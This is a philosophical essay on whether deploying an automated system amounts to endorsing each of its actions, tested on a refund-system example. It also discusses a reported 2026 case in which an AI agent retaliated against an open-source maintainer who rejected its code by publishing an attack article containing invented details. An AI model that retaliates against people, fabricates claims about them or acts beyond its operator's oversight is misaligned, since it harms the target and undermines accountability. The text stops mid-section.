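# Whether deploying an automated system implies endorsement of each of its later actions

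## The inference and the terms it uses

Companies, public bodies and individuals increasingly use automated systems for work such as approving loans, ranking job applications, settling refund claims, and writing and publishing text. Whoever deploys such a system chooses it, but they usually do not choose each of its later actions and often never see them. Whether choosing the system amounts to endorsing everything it then does is a question in the philosophy of responsibility, and the answer affects whom a person harmed by the system can blame, question or sue.

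### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's proposed change to the library's code under a rule that a human who understands the code must stand behind every contribution. The agent then searched his record of contributions and the wider internet for material about him, and posted an article that attributed the rejection to insecurity, prejudice and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom". The article presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh describes the episode in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

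The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to act on their computers and across the internet with little oversight. Its operator came forward anonymously after six days, in a statement that The Shamblog reproduced. The operator described a social experiment in which the agent was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator's messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and claimed not to know why the agent wrote it. Afterwards the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running.

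It is uncertain whether the operator approved the attack. The agent published it eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, which The Shamblog treats as good evidence that the agent was acting alone. Gizmodo was more sceptical and pointed to an earlier post on the agent's blog that looked like a template. Shambaugh, who was the target, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the piece without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human produced the text. If the operator approved the attack, they endorsed it outright, and no inference from deployment is needed. The inference matters in the likelier case, where the operator deployed the agent but did not direct or approve the article.

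On that account, the operator plainly endorsed the coding work by setting the agent running. It is harder to say what the operator endorsed in the file that defined the agent's personality. A critic could cite its lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out" as the source of the attack. In defence, the operator could cite "Don't be an asshole", though "Everything else is fair game" came shortly after it. The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it as it went along. The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" was added, so the text in force on the day of the attack may not be the text that the operator chose.

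### The argument in four premises

"In theory, whoever deployed any given agent is responsible for its actions," Shambaugh wrote in his first post. People often say this without saying why it should be so. One way to supply the missing reasons runs through endorsement:

1. The deployer chose to deploy the system.
2. Choosing to deploy it is endorsing its policy.
3. Whoever endorses a policy endorses each action it produces.
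4. Endorsed actions are the endorser's own, and the endorser is responsible for them.

It follows that every action of the system is the deployer's own, and that the deployer is responsible for every one.

The argument is a reconstruction, and the closest published statements each supply only a part of it. The nearest, Loi and Spielkamp's *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), describes an ideal case in which a human delegates tasks to an artificial agent and every task serves the human's goal as the human intended. The human controls the system indirectly, since there is a reasonable guarantee that its actions merely implement the human's will. The human also fully understands how relying on the system affects their own beliefs and perhaps their values. Under those conditions the human keeps full moral and causal responsibility for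 what the system does. Loi and Spielkamp add that such delegation rarely occurs, so they do not advocate the inference. They stipulate the fit between will and action only for the ideal case, while premises 2 and 3 assert it for every case.

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some support to premise 2. It describes an online content filter whose design embodies the intentions of its developers, their managers and their clients, so that the filter treats each input according to their ideas of what is appropriate. But the entry also stresses that people use technologies in ways their designers did not foresee, which weighs against the premise. Premise 4 resembles an August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, that a person, not an agentic tool, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt,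 where Masnick and Moody write, reported the ruling and remarked that the hard part is working out which person.

In symbols, π is the system's policy, s is a situation it meets, and π(s) is the action that the policy yields there. In this case, s is the rejection of a piece of code and π(s) is the attack on Shambaugh. Premise 2 takes us from the decision to deploy to an endorsement of π. Premise 3 takes us from an endorsement of π to an endorsement of π(s) for every s, including situations that the deployer never imagined. Premise 4 takes us from an endorsement of π(s) to responsibility for π(s). The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion is true if all four premises are. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say which premise fails. An operator who says "I never approved of that personality" disputes premise 2, while one who says "I approved of the personality, but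 not of what came out of it" disputes premise 3.

### Deployer, policy and acceptance

A deployer is the person or organisation that decides to put a system to work and could withdraw it. In the Matplotlib case this is the operator. The firms whose models the operator used do not qualify, and Shambaugh observes that no central actor can shut such agents down. The operator could switch the agent off, and so had more control than the agent claimed in a comment disputing that "the operator is responsible". The agent argued that an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh eventually asked for the agent to be switched off, and its account soon went quiet.

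A policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what a system does in each situation. "Refuse any claim that arrives more than thirty days after delivery" is a written policy. A system that has learned from a company's past decisions also has a policy, even if nobody has ever put it into words. A policy depends on more than the system's instructions. MJ Rathbun's policy, for example, depended on both its personality file and the underlying language model, and the operator switched between several models from several providers.

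Endorsement is a favourable stance towards something, taken as one's own and for reasons one accepts, though philosophers dispute what such a stance consists in. Acceptance is weaker, a willingness to go along with something without favouring it. Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a woman who uses a social network because all her friends do. Its algorithm is designed to keep her looking at the screen, at the expense of time with those friends that she would find more rewarding. She accepts that aim because it comes bundled with a service she has most reason to use, and she would drop it if she could. They also describe acceptance through ignorance, as when a man consents to an experiment on a dating app without understanding it and receives a match he would have rejected had he known how the app chose her. Both people use a system without favouring what it does, so premise 2 does not follow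 from use alone. A company that deploys a system because its competitors have one, or because it misunderstood the sales material, may be in much the same position.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" in premise 4 has several meanings, and none of the moral ones is just a matter of having caused something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but whether they deserve blame is an open question. Starting an agent is a little like flipping that switch, and much of the disagreement about deployers is about what they had reason to expect.

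Attributability is the kind of responsibility a person has for an action that expresses who they are or what they value. A shop assistant who refuses a valid refund because she despises poor customers reveals something about herself, even if no one ever complains. In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from a second kind of responsibility, which Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, summarizes as a matter of whether it is fair to sanction someone for what they did.

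Answerability is the sense of responsibility in which others may demand a person's reasons. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a full theory of responsibility needs it alongside Watson's two senses. In one of his examples, a husband, George, misses his wife Martha's hints every year and buys her the same carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is disappointed in him but doesn't seek to punish him. His conduct still reflects what he takes to be important, and she may hold him responsible for that.

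Blameworthiness is the kind of responsibility that makes resentment, indignation or punishment fitting. Watson and Shoemaker call it accountability. In Shoemaker's companion example, George has had several affairs, and Martha, furious, swings a golf club at him. The word "accountability" causes confusion in writing about AI, where it often covers several things. Loi and Spielkamp, for example, use it to cover responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanctions.

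Liability is a duty, usually a legal one, to bear the cost of an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. For example, a manufacturer of hazardous material can owe compensation for harm the material causes even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. In the 1990s, the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum proposed treating software developers similarly, as Trystan Goetze recounts in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA.

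Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that shares Shoemaker's main title, rejects the division of moral responsibility into three kinds and argues that answerability is the only one. Suppose Martha loses patience over the carnations and lets her resentment show. Nothing about George or his conduct has changed, so her new reaction cannot reveal a new kind of responsibility in him. On Smith's view, the affairs are only a more serious failing than the flowers. This is a fair warning against inferring kinds of responsibility from people's reactions. The practical distinctions remain, because Smith agrees that the severity of a response should vary with the seriousness of the failure, and she treats legal responsibility as a separate matter.

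Premise 4 is most plausible for attributability. If someone favours an action for reasons they accept, the action expresses something they value. The premise is largely irrelevant to liability, since the law can impose a cost on someone regardless of what anyone favoured. Showing that an action is attributable to the deployer therefore doesn't establish that the deployer must pay for it.

### Responsibility without endorsement

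Premise 4 makes endorsement sufficient for responsibility, but does not make it necessary. Even if the operator of MJ Rathbun could prove that they never endorsed the attack, they could still be responsible for it on other grounds.

Loi and Spielkamp argue that delegating remains the human's own act, however badly it goes. Shambaugh can therefore ask why the operator gave a combative agent a public blog and told it not to check back, and why it was still running six days later. Smith goes further and holds people answerable for many unintentional omissions, and even for what they fail to notice, because these generally reflect what they think matters. By that standard, the operator must answer for not checking on the agent. But that is different from answering for the attack as if the operator had written it, which is what the four-premise argument claims.

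Other grounds for holding a deployer responsible do not depend on the deployer's attitudes. Goetze compares the makers and users of automated systems to parents, who cannot fully control or predict what their children do but are still expected to apologise and put things right. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if nobody knew of or reviewed what the agents did. A company can therefore owe money under terms that nobody at the company has read or favoured.

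Whether anyone can enforce such responsibility is a separate question. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) assessed OpenClaw using 20 diagnostic questions, with the attack on Shambaugh as evidence, and found 17 of the 20 conditions that in their view defeat accountability. One was that the agent was the only actor anyone could identify. Under Smith's definition, however, people are answerable when it makes sense to demand reasons from them, even if nobody is in a position to do so. An anonymous operator is therefore hard to reach but no less answerable. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain harms leave a responsibility gap, where it seems somebody should be responsible but nobody is.

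### The refund example

The Matplotlib case is dramatic and its facts are unclear, so the premises are easier to test on a more ordinary example. A retailer deploys a system that decides 10,000 refund claims a month and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 wrong decisions a month, or 1,200 a year. Some of these deny valid claims, and others pay claims that the retailer's terms exclude. The retailer knows the error rate but not which claims the system will get wrong, and no employee looks at a claim unless a customer complains.

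If the four premises hold, the retailer has endorsed all 120,000 of the year's decisions, including the 1,200 that its own staff would reverse as soon as they saw them. The retailer could reply that it accepts the error rate and endorses none of the errors. But it will also want to count the 9,900 correct decisions each month as its own, and nobody at the retailer looked at most of those either.

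Suppose a customer makes a valid claim for a broken kettle and the system refuses it. The retailer owes her the price of the kettle, whether or not it approved of the refusal. She can also ask for reasons, and "the system decided" is a poor one; as Goetze notes, even the most accurate system may still produce errors, and someone has to be accountable for them. Whether she would be justified in resenting the retailer depends on its conduct, such as whether it offers a working appeal and whether it could have lowered the error rate cheaply. She would find it hardest to show that the refusal expresses the retailer's values, and for that she would need something like premises 2 and 3.

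## What it is to endorse something

Premise 2 equates choosing to deploy a system with endorsing its policy. The best-known accounts of endorsement come from the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Michael Bratman, who were asking what makes a desire a person's own. Their question applies fairly well to deployers. People have desires they did not choose and must decide how to regard them, much as a retailer that buys a refund system gets a policy that someone else wrote or trained. Companies may not have attitudes, so the examples below concern the manager who decides to deploy the system.

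### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Frankfurt set out his first account in a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A person's will, in Frankfurt's usage, is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates a second-order desire without a second-order volition by imagining a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug.

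Frankfurt says that someone who forms a second-order volition in favour of a desire identifies with that desire and makes it more truly their own. He compares three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, but always gives in. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to prevail, though he may reason cleverly about how to get the drug. All three take the drug, but only the willing addict endorses taking it. This poses a difficulty for premise 2, because three managers could run the same refund system and differ in the same way about its policy.

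Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. Adding it to a conflict of desires doesn't make any of them more representative of the person, who may not care about the second-order volition either. A third-order desire would have the same problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary because it just cuts the series off.

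Frankfurt later proposed, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), that people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with it. He explained satisfaction as "an absence of restlessness or resistance" (quoted by the philosopher Christopher Evan Franklin). Because satisfaction is not a further desire, it needs no other desire to support it. Franklin replies that people can act on their own decisions while still feeling restless about them. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that Frankfurt's account fails because it still relies on the attitudes people take towards their own desires.

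Satisfaction may be too weak a test of whether deployers endorse a system's policy. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, describes a willing acceptance of one's desires that may come with approval or "in weary resignation", and calls it the default condition. If resignation is enough, almost any deployer who isn't fighting their system endorses its policy, and so does Loi and Spielkamp's social-network user, who would drop the algorithm if she could. That makes endorsement too broad. However, "The Faintest Passion" also requires the satisfaction to come from the person's understanding of their own condition. A manager who is untroubled by wrong refusals because she has never read one does not meet that requirement.

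Frankfurt's account gives premise 2 some support. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose conditioning may have given them perfectly orderly second-order volitions, and concedes that the problem affects his own account too. Frankfurt's answer is that people become responsible for a disposition by identifying with it, whether or not they caused themselves to have it. By the same reasoning, a manager cannot disown a policy merely because a vendor trained it. But to be responsible for the policy, she still has to identify with it, and buying it may not involve that.

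### Watson on valuing

Watson's own account begins with the difference between wanting something and thinking it worthwhile. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and ends that they would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. These values, combined with beliefs about the facts, lead to judgements about what to do, all things considered. Watson's answer to the regress is that people can reject some of their values from the standpoint of their other values, but someone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint left.

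Watson's account fits deployers better than Frankfurt's, because Watson thinks people usually ask which course of action is worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires should move them. It also gives a direct counterexample to premise 2. Suppose a manager believes staff should review every refusal, but deploys the system without review because she fears missing a quarterly target. She has chosen to deploy it against her own judgement, so she does not endorse her choice.

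The main objection is that people sometimes embrace what they do not judge best. Watson raised it himself in 1987, and Franklin considers it the most pressing problem for the earlier view. Someone may do something wholeheartedly because it is thrilling, while admitting that another course would be better. A defender of Watson can reply that this person still sees something good in the thrill. The defender then gives up the claim that endorsement always follows a person's overall ranking, but keeps the link between endorsing something and finding some value in it. That link is missing for the frightened manager, who sees nothing good in unreviewed refusals.

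### Bratman on self-governing policies

Bratman keeps Frankfurt's idea of higher and lower levels but builds the higher level out of intentions he calls self-governing policies. A "policy" here is a person's general plan for a kind of situation, not the rule that a system follows. A self-governing policy settles how much weight to give something in deciding what to do. For example, a person might resolve never to count their wish for revenge as a reason. Roughly, people endorse a desire if they have a self-governing policy of treating it as a reason, no other such policy of theirs conflicts with that one, and they actually treat the desire as a reason.

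Bratman agrees with Watson that a hierarchy of mere desires would not show where a person stands. According to a review of his essay collection *Structures of Agency*, he answers that intentions do more than desires to connect a person's earlier and later selves. When someone intends to do something tomorrow, the intention is about doing it themselves, and they will later act with that plan in mind. On a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, such connections help to make someone the same person over time. If so, when a person's plans control a desire, the person is controlling it.

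Franklin disputes this using Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict. He argues that the addict's craving also connects his mental states over time, yet the addict is alienated from it. Bratman can reply that intentions refer to the person's other states as part of their function, which cravings need not do. Franklin also describes Kevin, who is torn about how to spend his summer, has a sudden awakening and decides to devote it to his family. The decision seems to be Kevin's own even though he has no settled policy that supports it. Bratman later widened the account to include ideals, such as an ideal of citizenship, that guide deliberation without being definite plans. Franklin doesn't think this meets his criticism.

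Bratman's work on planning shows how deploying a system differs from having a standing commitment. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) points out that an intention normally persists and the person later acts on an updated version of it. The original intention does not "reach its ghostly hand over time" to produce the action. A deployed system doesn't depend on such updating. If a manager switches one on in January, it can still be refusing refund claims in November, even if she has not thought about them since. Bratman also discusses Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens. Ulysses successfully managed his later conduct, but he was not governing himself when the sirens called.

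These accounts still compete, and Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that "endorsement" covers two distinct things that theories of autonomy need to separate. But on all these accounts, whether someone endorses a policy depends on how they regard it or what weight they give it, and switching a system on does not settle that.

### Permission, accepted risk and foresight

Permitting something is different from favouring it. A parent may let an adult son get a tattoo in the family kitchen and still dislike the tattoo. The personality file in the Matplotlib case contained both permissions and instructions. "Everything else is fair game" permitted a vast range of conduct without recommending any of it, whereas "Don't stand down" was an instruction about how to behave. The second line is much better evidence of what the operator favoured, if the operator wrote it.

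The retailer could also say that it accepts the risk of errors but endorses none of them. Watson's comparison of two men who abstain from sex suggests a way to test that claim. One values sex but values celibacy more, so he thinks he loses something by abstaining. The other thinks his desires are the devil's work and that he loses nothing by abstaining. We can likewise ask whether the retailer would lose anything it values if all 1,200 yearly errors disappeared at no cost. If it would simply be pleased, it accepted the errors without endorsing them.

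A deployer may also foresee a harm without intending it. This distinction is central to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual modern form, the doctrine sometimes permits people to cause a harm that they foresee but intend neither as an end nor as a means. The act must not be wrong in itself, and the good it achieves must be important enough to justify the harm. In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while a strategic bomber destroys a weapons factory knowing that the blast will kill the same number of civilians nearby.

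In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman explained the difference between the two bombers by what each has to plan. The terror bomber must work out how to kill the civilians, and must reject any other operation that would cause the enemy to evacuate them. The strategic bomber has no such reason to keep them in place. The same test applies to the retailer. If the manager would welcome a fix for wrong refusals, she foresees them without intending them. If she turns down a free fix because the refusals save money, she has made them part of her plan.

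Some philosophers deny that this distinction matters morally. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick counted all foreseen consequences as intended for the purposes of moral discussion, because people cannot escape responsibility for foreseen harm by saying that they did not desire it. His argument is about responsibility, and he did not think that people favour whatever they foresee, so premise 2 would still need a separate defence even if he was right.

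### Endorsement under a description

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who poisons the people in a house by pumping water that someone has poisoned into its tank. On her view he performs one action, which we can describe as moving his arm, operating the pump, filling the tank or poisoning the household. She held that an action can be intentional under some descriptions and not others, so if he doesn't know about the poison, he fills the tank intentionally but does not poison anyone intentionally.

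Endorsement works the same way, because people favour things for reasons, and a reason usually supports an action under one description and not another. Suppose the retailer's system takes two seconds to refuse a widow's valid claim for a heater that never worked. That event is both a quick settlement and a refusal of her claim. The manager wants quick settlements because they reduce costs and spare customers a long wait. Neither reason supports refusing the widow, since the system could have paid her just as quickly. The manager can therefore endorse settling claims quickly without endorsing the refusal, even though both describe the same event.

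Almost any harmful act has some innocent description, so this may look like an easy way to evade responsibility. In 1967, Philippa Foot discussed explorers who are trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth, and who have a stick of dynamite. She thought it ridiculous for them to claim that they intended to blow him to pieces but not to kill him. Likewise, a manager who tells the system to refuse every claim without a paper receipt cannot endorse that rule and disown the refusal of customers who lost their receipts. Philosophers have not agreed on a test for when two descriptions are too close to separate. But speed and wrongful refusal can be separated, because 99% of the retailer's decisions are correct and just as fast.

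The relevant description also has to come from the manager's actual reasons for deploying the system, not from an excuse she invents later. If she chose the supplier that promised the most refusals, or if her bonus depends on the number of refusals, she probably didn't favour the system under the description "settling claims quickly".

### Five deployers

Suppose a branch manager deploys a refund system because head office told her to. If she had no power to refuse or withdraw it, head office is the real deployer, and the question of endorsement applies to head office instead. If she had some discretion, she may have judged that following the instruction was right. On Watson's account, she then endorses complying, which need not involve favouring the policy. On Bratman's, she may give weight to her employer's instructions and none to what the system achieves. Only Frankfurt's account would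 make the policy her own, by counting weary resignation as endorsement, and that is a good reason not to count it.

Another manager runs the system on real claims for a month to find its faults, while her staff check every decision before it takes effect. She resembles Frankfurt's physician, who wants to have the craving but not to act on it. She wants the system to apply its policy, but does not want the policy to determine what customers receive. She may even be pleased to find a wrong refusal, because she was looking for one. Her case would be different if she let wrong refusals stand to see how many customers complained, because she would then be using their losses as a means to her end.

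*The indifferent deployer.* A third manager gets the system as part of an accounting package and leaves it on without wondering how it treats customers. He is like the wanton addict. Frankfurt says it would be misleading to call the wanton neutral, because that would suggest he finds both outcomes acceptable, when he has taken no position. The indifferent manager doesn't endorse the policy on any of the accounts of endorsement. He may still deserve more criticism than a manager who studied the policy and mistakenly approved of it, but he would deserve it for his lack of care.

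*The deployer who hopes for harm.* A fourth manager hopes the system will wrongly refuse valid claims, because few customers appeal. If this is a passing wish that she rejects, like the squash player's urge, she does not endorse the refusals. But if she chose the system because she expected wrongful refusals to save money, she does endorse them, even though she could not say which customers would lose out. The conclusion that defenders of premise 2 want is then true, but it follows from her reasons for choosing the system, and a competitor may have deployed the same system without endorsing any wrongful refusal.

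The fifth manager, who is the hardest to assess, learns that the system wrongly refused the widow's claim and leaves it running. She can no longer say that she has no attitude to the refusal because she doesn't know about it. But if she pays the widow, reports the fault and keeps the system on because the alternative is a three-month backlog, she has rejected that refusal while accepting the risk of others. If she instead reads the widow's file and lets the refusal stand, leaving it in place is her own act, and she has made a decision about the widow's claim in particular.

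Even then, she may have acted from laziness or fear of her superiors, without favouring the result. Continued deployment is stronger evidence of endorsement when the error is more specific and easier to correct, especially if she has had plenty of time. The operator of MJ Rathbun gave mixed evidence. Telling the agent to "act more professional" indicates some disapproval of the attack, but leaving it running for days indicates that the disapproval was not strong. Under the legal doctrine of ratification, later approval can be treated as if it had been given in advance, provided certain conditions are met.

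### Deployment and tacit consent

Political philosophers have long argued over a similar inference, from living in a country to consenting to its government. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke claimed that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, even if they only rent a room for a week or travel on the highway. David Hume replied in 1748 that a peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea to escape.

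In the 1970s, A. John Simmons worked out when silence or inaction amounts to consent. In his example, a company chairman proposes moving a meeting and asks if anyone objects. If nobody does, the board members have consented. Simmons requires, among other things, that people know the situation calls for consent or dissent, have a real opportunity to object, and know an acceptable and reasonably easy way to do so. Objecting must also not have extremely harmful consequences for them. Most residents of a country don't meet these conditions, because nobody has ever presented staying there to them as a choice about the government's authority.

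Deployers come closer to consenting than residents do in some ways, because switching on a system is a deliberate act and a deployer can by definition withdraw it. A retailer with a trial period, a workable alternative and a contract it can cancel cheaply may meet all the conditions for consenting to use the system, but it is much less likely to meet them for each part of the policy. The manager may have no idea that anyone will treat the launch as approval of the system's rules, and may never learn what the rules are. If the policy is learned, she may be unable to reject one part without giving up the whole system, and a retailer that has dismissed its refund staff cannot easily go back. If she is told of a specific error and has a simple way to override decisions, her silence is much more like a board member's.

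Meeting Simmons's conditions would still not show endorsement. Consent changes what people owe or may do to one another, and people often consent to things they dislike, such as an early meeting. Simmons distinguishes consent from acts that merely suggest a favourable attitude, or that create the same obligations as consent would. The comparison with residence could at best show that deployers are bound as if they had agreed to the policy. That might be a good reason to hold them accountable, but it would replace premise 2 instead of supporting it.

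Deploying a system shows that the deployer preferred running it to the alternatives they had in mind. If they preferred it because they valued something about its work, they endorse its policy under that description, such as "a way of settling claims quickly". If they also knew the error rate, they accepted it. A defensible version of premise 2 is therefore: "Someone who chooses a system because they value what it does in some respect endorses its policy in that respect." This version excludes the indifferent manager and the manager who merely followed orders. To find out what any other deployer endorsed, we need to find out why they deployed the system. Their purchasing criteria and their response to complaints are useful evidence, perhaps more useful than their own account, since people can misreport their attitudes.

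## From endorsing a policy to endorsing each action

Suppose the retailer endorses its refund system's policy, having studied the alternatives and chosen it for good reasons. Under Premise 3, the retailer then also endorses every action the policy produces, including the refusal of the widow's valid claim. Whether this follows depends on how the reasons for choosing a policy relate to the reasons for each action under it.

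### What the retailer gains

A clerk costs the retailer £4 a claim and gets 3% of claims wrong. The system costs £0.10 a claim and gets 1% wrong. Each error costs £50 on average, counting both the loss to whoever bears it and the work of putting it right. For 10,000 claims a month, the figures are:

| | Clerks | System |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | £40,000 | £1,000 |
| Expected errors | 300 | 100 |
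| Cost of errors | £15,000 | £5,000 |
| Total | £55,000 | £6,000 |

The system saves £49,000 a month and makes a third as many errors, so even a retailer that cared only about its customers would have reason to deploy it. But it is practically certain to make some errors. If errors are independent, the chance of a month without any is less than one in 10^43.

Most of the saving comes from the lower running cost. The system would be cheaper than the clerks as long as it made fewer than 1,080 errors a month, so the decision to deploy it shows little about how the retailer regards errors. The system's 100 errors are also not necessarily among the 300 that the clerks would have made. A clerk might well have paid the widow, so the retailer cannot tell her that she would have lost out anyway.

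### Best policies and best actions

There is a mathematical reason to think that premise 3 might hold. Let s be a situation as the system observes it, P(s) the probability of that situation, and U(a | s) the expected value of taking action a in it. The expected value of a policy π, summed over all situations, is then

EU(π) = Σ P(s) × U(π(s) | s).

Suppose the deployer can choose any function from observations to actions, however complex. A policy's expected value is then a sum with a separate term for each observation, and the deployer can maximize each term without affecting the others. If a policy took an inferior action in some situation that might arise, the deployer could improve the policy by changing only that action. So the policy with the highest expected value also takes the best action given each observation. Someone who endorsed a policy because it was the best of all possible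 policies would have the same sort of reason to endorse each of its actions.

Few deployers can make that substitution, because they usually have only a few systems to choose from. Suppose the retailer can buy one of two systems at the same price. Each month 100 claims concern gifts, so the name on the claim does not match the name on the order, and 80 of these claims are valid. System A refuses all the gift claims, making 80 errors, and makes 20 more on the other 9,900 claims. System B pays all the gift claims, making 20 errors, and makes 280 more on the others. The retailer should buy A, which makes 100 errors to B's 300. Yet each gift claim A refuses has an expected cost of £40, compared with £10 if it were paid. Nobody sells a version of A that pays gift claims, which would make only 40 errors a month.

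The retailer can therefore choose the best policy on offer while knowing in advance that some of its actions will be mistakes by the retailer's own standards. For example, A will refuse the widow's claim if her heater was a present from her son. A manager who wrote the rule about gifts herself could hardly disown that refusal, but one who bought the rule as part of a package, and would delete it if she could, has a much better case for doing so.

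Even with an unlimited menu, not every action would turn out well. If the retailer could get the improved version of A, 20 of the 100 gift payments would go to people with no right to a refund. Each payment would be the best decision on the information available, but those 20 would still be wrong. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, observes that an act can even be the best bet when we know for certain that it will not turn out best. Suppose a claim is as likely to be valid as not, and a £4 phone call would settle it. Paying or refusing at once has an expected cost of £25, so the retailer should call, even though it knows that one of the other two options would cost nothing.

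The proof doesn't cover situations the deployer considers impossible, because changing the action there doesn't change the sum. The operator of MJ Rathbun may never have wondered what the agent would do when somebody rejected its code. The proof also assumes that P(s) stays the same whichever policy the deployer picks. That assumption fails when other people react to the policy itself, as they do to threats.

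### The lottery and preface paradoxes

If the retailer says that it endorses each decision because each is very probably right, it faces the problem shown by the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In the version in *A Review of the Lottery Paradox*, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and anything with a probability above 0.99 counts as very likely. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems rational to accept, for each one, that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but everyone knows that one will.

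*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes a similar problem in ordinary academic life. An author believes every statement in her new book. Because readers found mistakes in her earlier books, she also writes in the preface that some errors must remain. She has good grounds for each of these beliefs, but they cannot all be true.

The retailer is in the author's position. Each of the system's decisions is 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that 300 decisions, slightly less than a day's work, are all right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At least one error is more likely than not after 69 decisions. If errors come in clusters, a run of 300 without errors is more likely, but the expected number of errors is still three.

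Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* presents the lottery as a conflict between three principles: it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough, it is rational to believe the conjunction of any two things one rationally believes, and it is not rational to believe a contradiction. Kyburg rejected the principle about conjunctions and jokingly called the insistence on applying it everywhere "conjunctivitis", as Makinson (2012) recalls in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*. On Kyburg's view, the retailer could stand behind each of the 300 decisions individually without standing behind all of them together. Once someone finds out which decision was wrong, the retailer can no longer stand behind that one, because it no longer has a 99% chance of being right.

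A stricter response is to accept only what is certain. The retailer could not then endorse any individual decision, and premise 3 would be false of every system that can make mistakes. Kyburg objected that this standard would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. The retailer also could not count the 9,900 correct decisions as its own, as it wants to.

Makinson originally answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that she would have to change her beliefs to make the set rational. In his later article, he allows that it can be reasonable to keep an inconsistent set, and he treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule with a risk of error that we can calculate. Two decisions that each have a 1% chance of being wrong have at most a 2% chance of including an error. This limit rises by a percentage point with each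 further decision, so at 100 decisions it reaches 100% and no longer rules out any level of risk. A retailer that took this view would endorse each decision provisionally, expect some to be wrong, and run an appeals process to find them.

Both paradoxes question the step from accepting each part to accepting the whole, whereas premise 3 goes from endorsing the whole to endorsing each part. Anyone who accepts a conjunction should accept each of its conjuncts, so premise 3 would be secure if endorsing the refund policy meant endorsing the statement "all these decisions are right". But the retailer thinks that statement is false. It endorses a policy that gets about 99% of decisions right, and that proportion doesn't establish whether any particular decision is right.

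The 99% is also only an average. When System A refuses a gift claim, it is right 20% of the time, so anyone who knows that the widow's heater was a gift cannot defend refusing her by citing the average.

### Rawls on rules and the cases under them

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) that the reasons for having a practice can differ in kind from the reasons for an action under it. He imagined a boy asking his father why a certain man went to jail. The father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father answers that it protects everyone else. A judge therefore considers what the accused did, while a legislator considers the future effects of the law.

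The implications for premise 3 depend on the type of rule. On what Rawls called the summary view, a rule sums up earlier decisions about similar cases. People adopt it because it gives the right answer often enough, or because they would make more mistakes judging each case themselves. They may set it aside when a case is unusual. The refund system fits this description well, since the retailer prefers it partly for its lower error rate, 1% rather than 3%. Someone who adopts a rule as a guide to correct decisions has a standard for criticising its results, and the refusal the widow received fails that standard.

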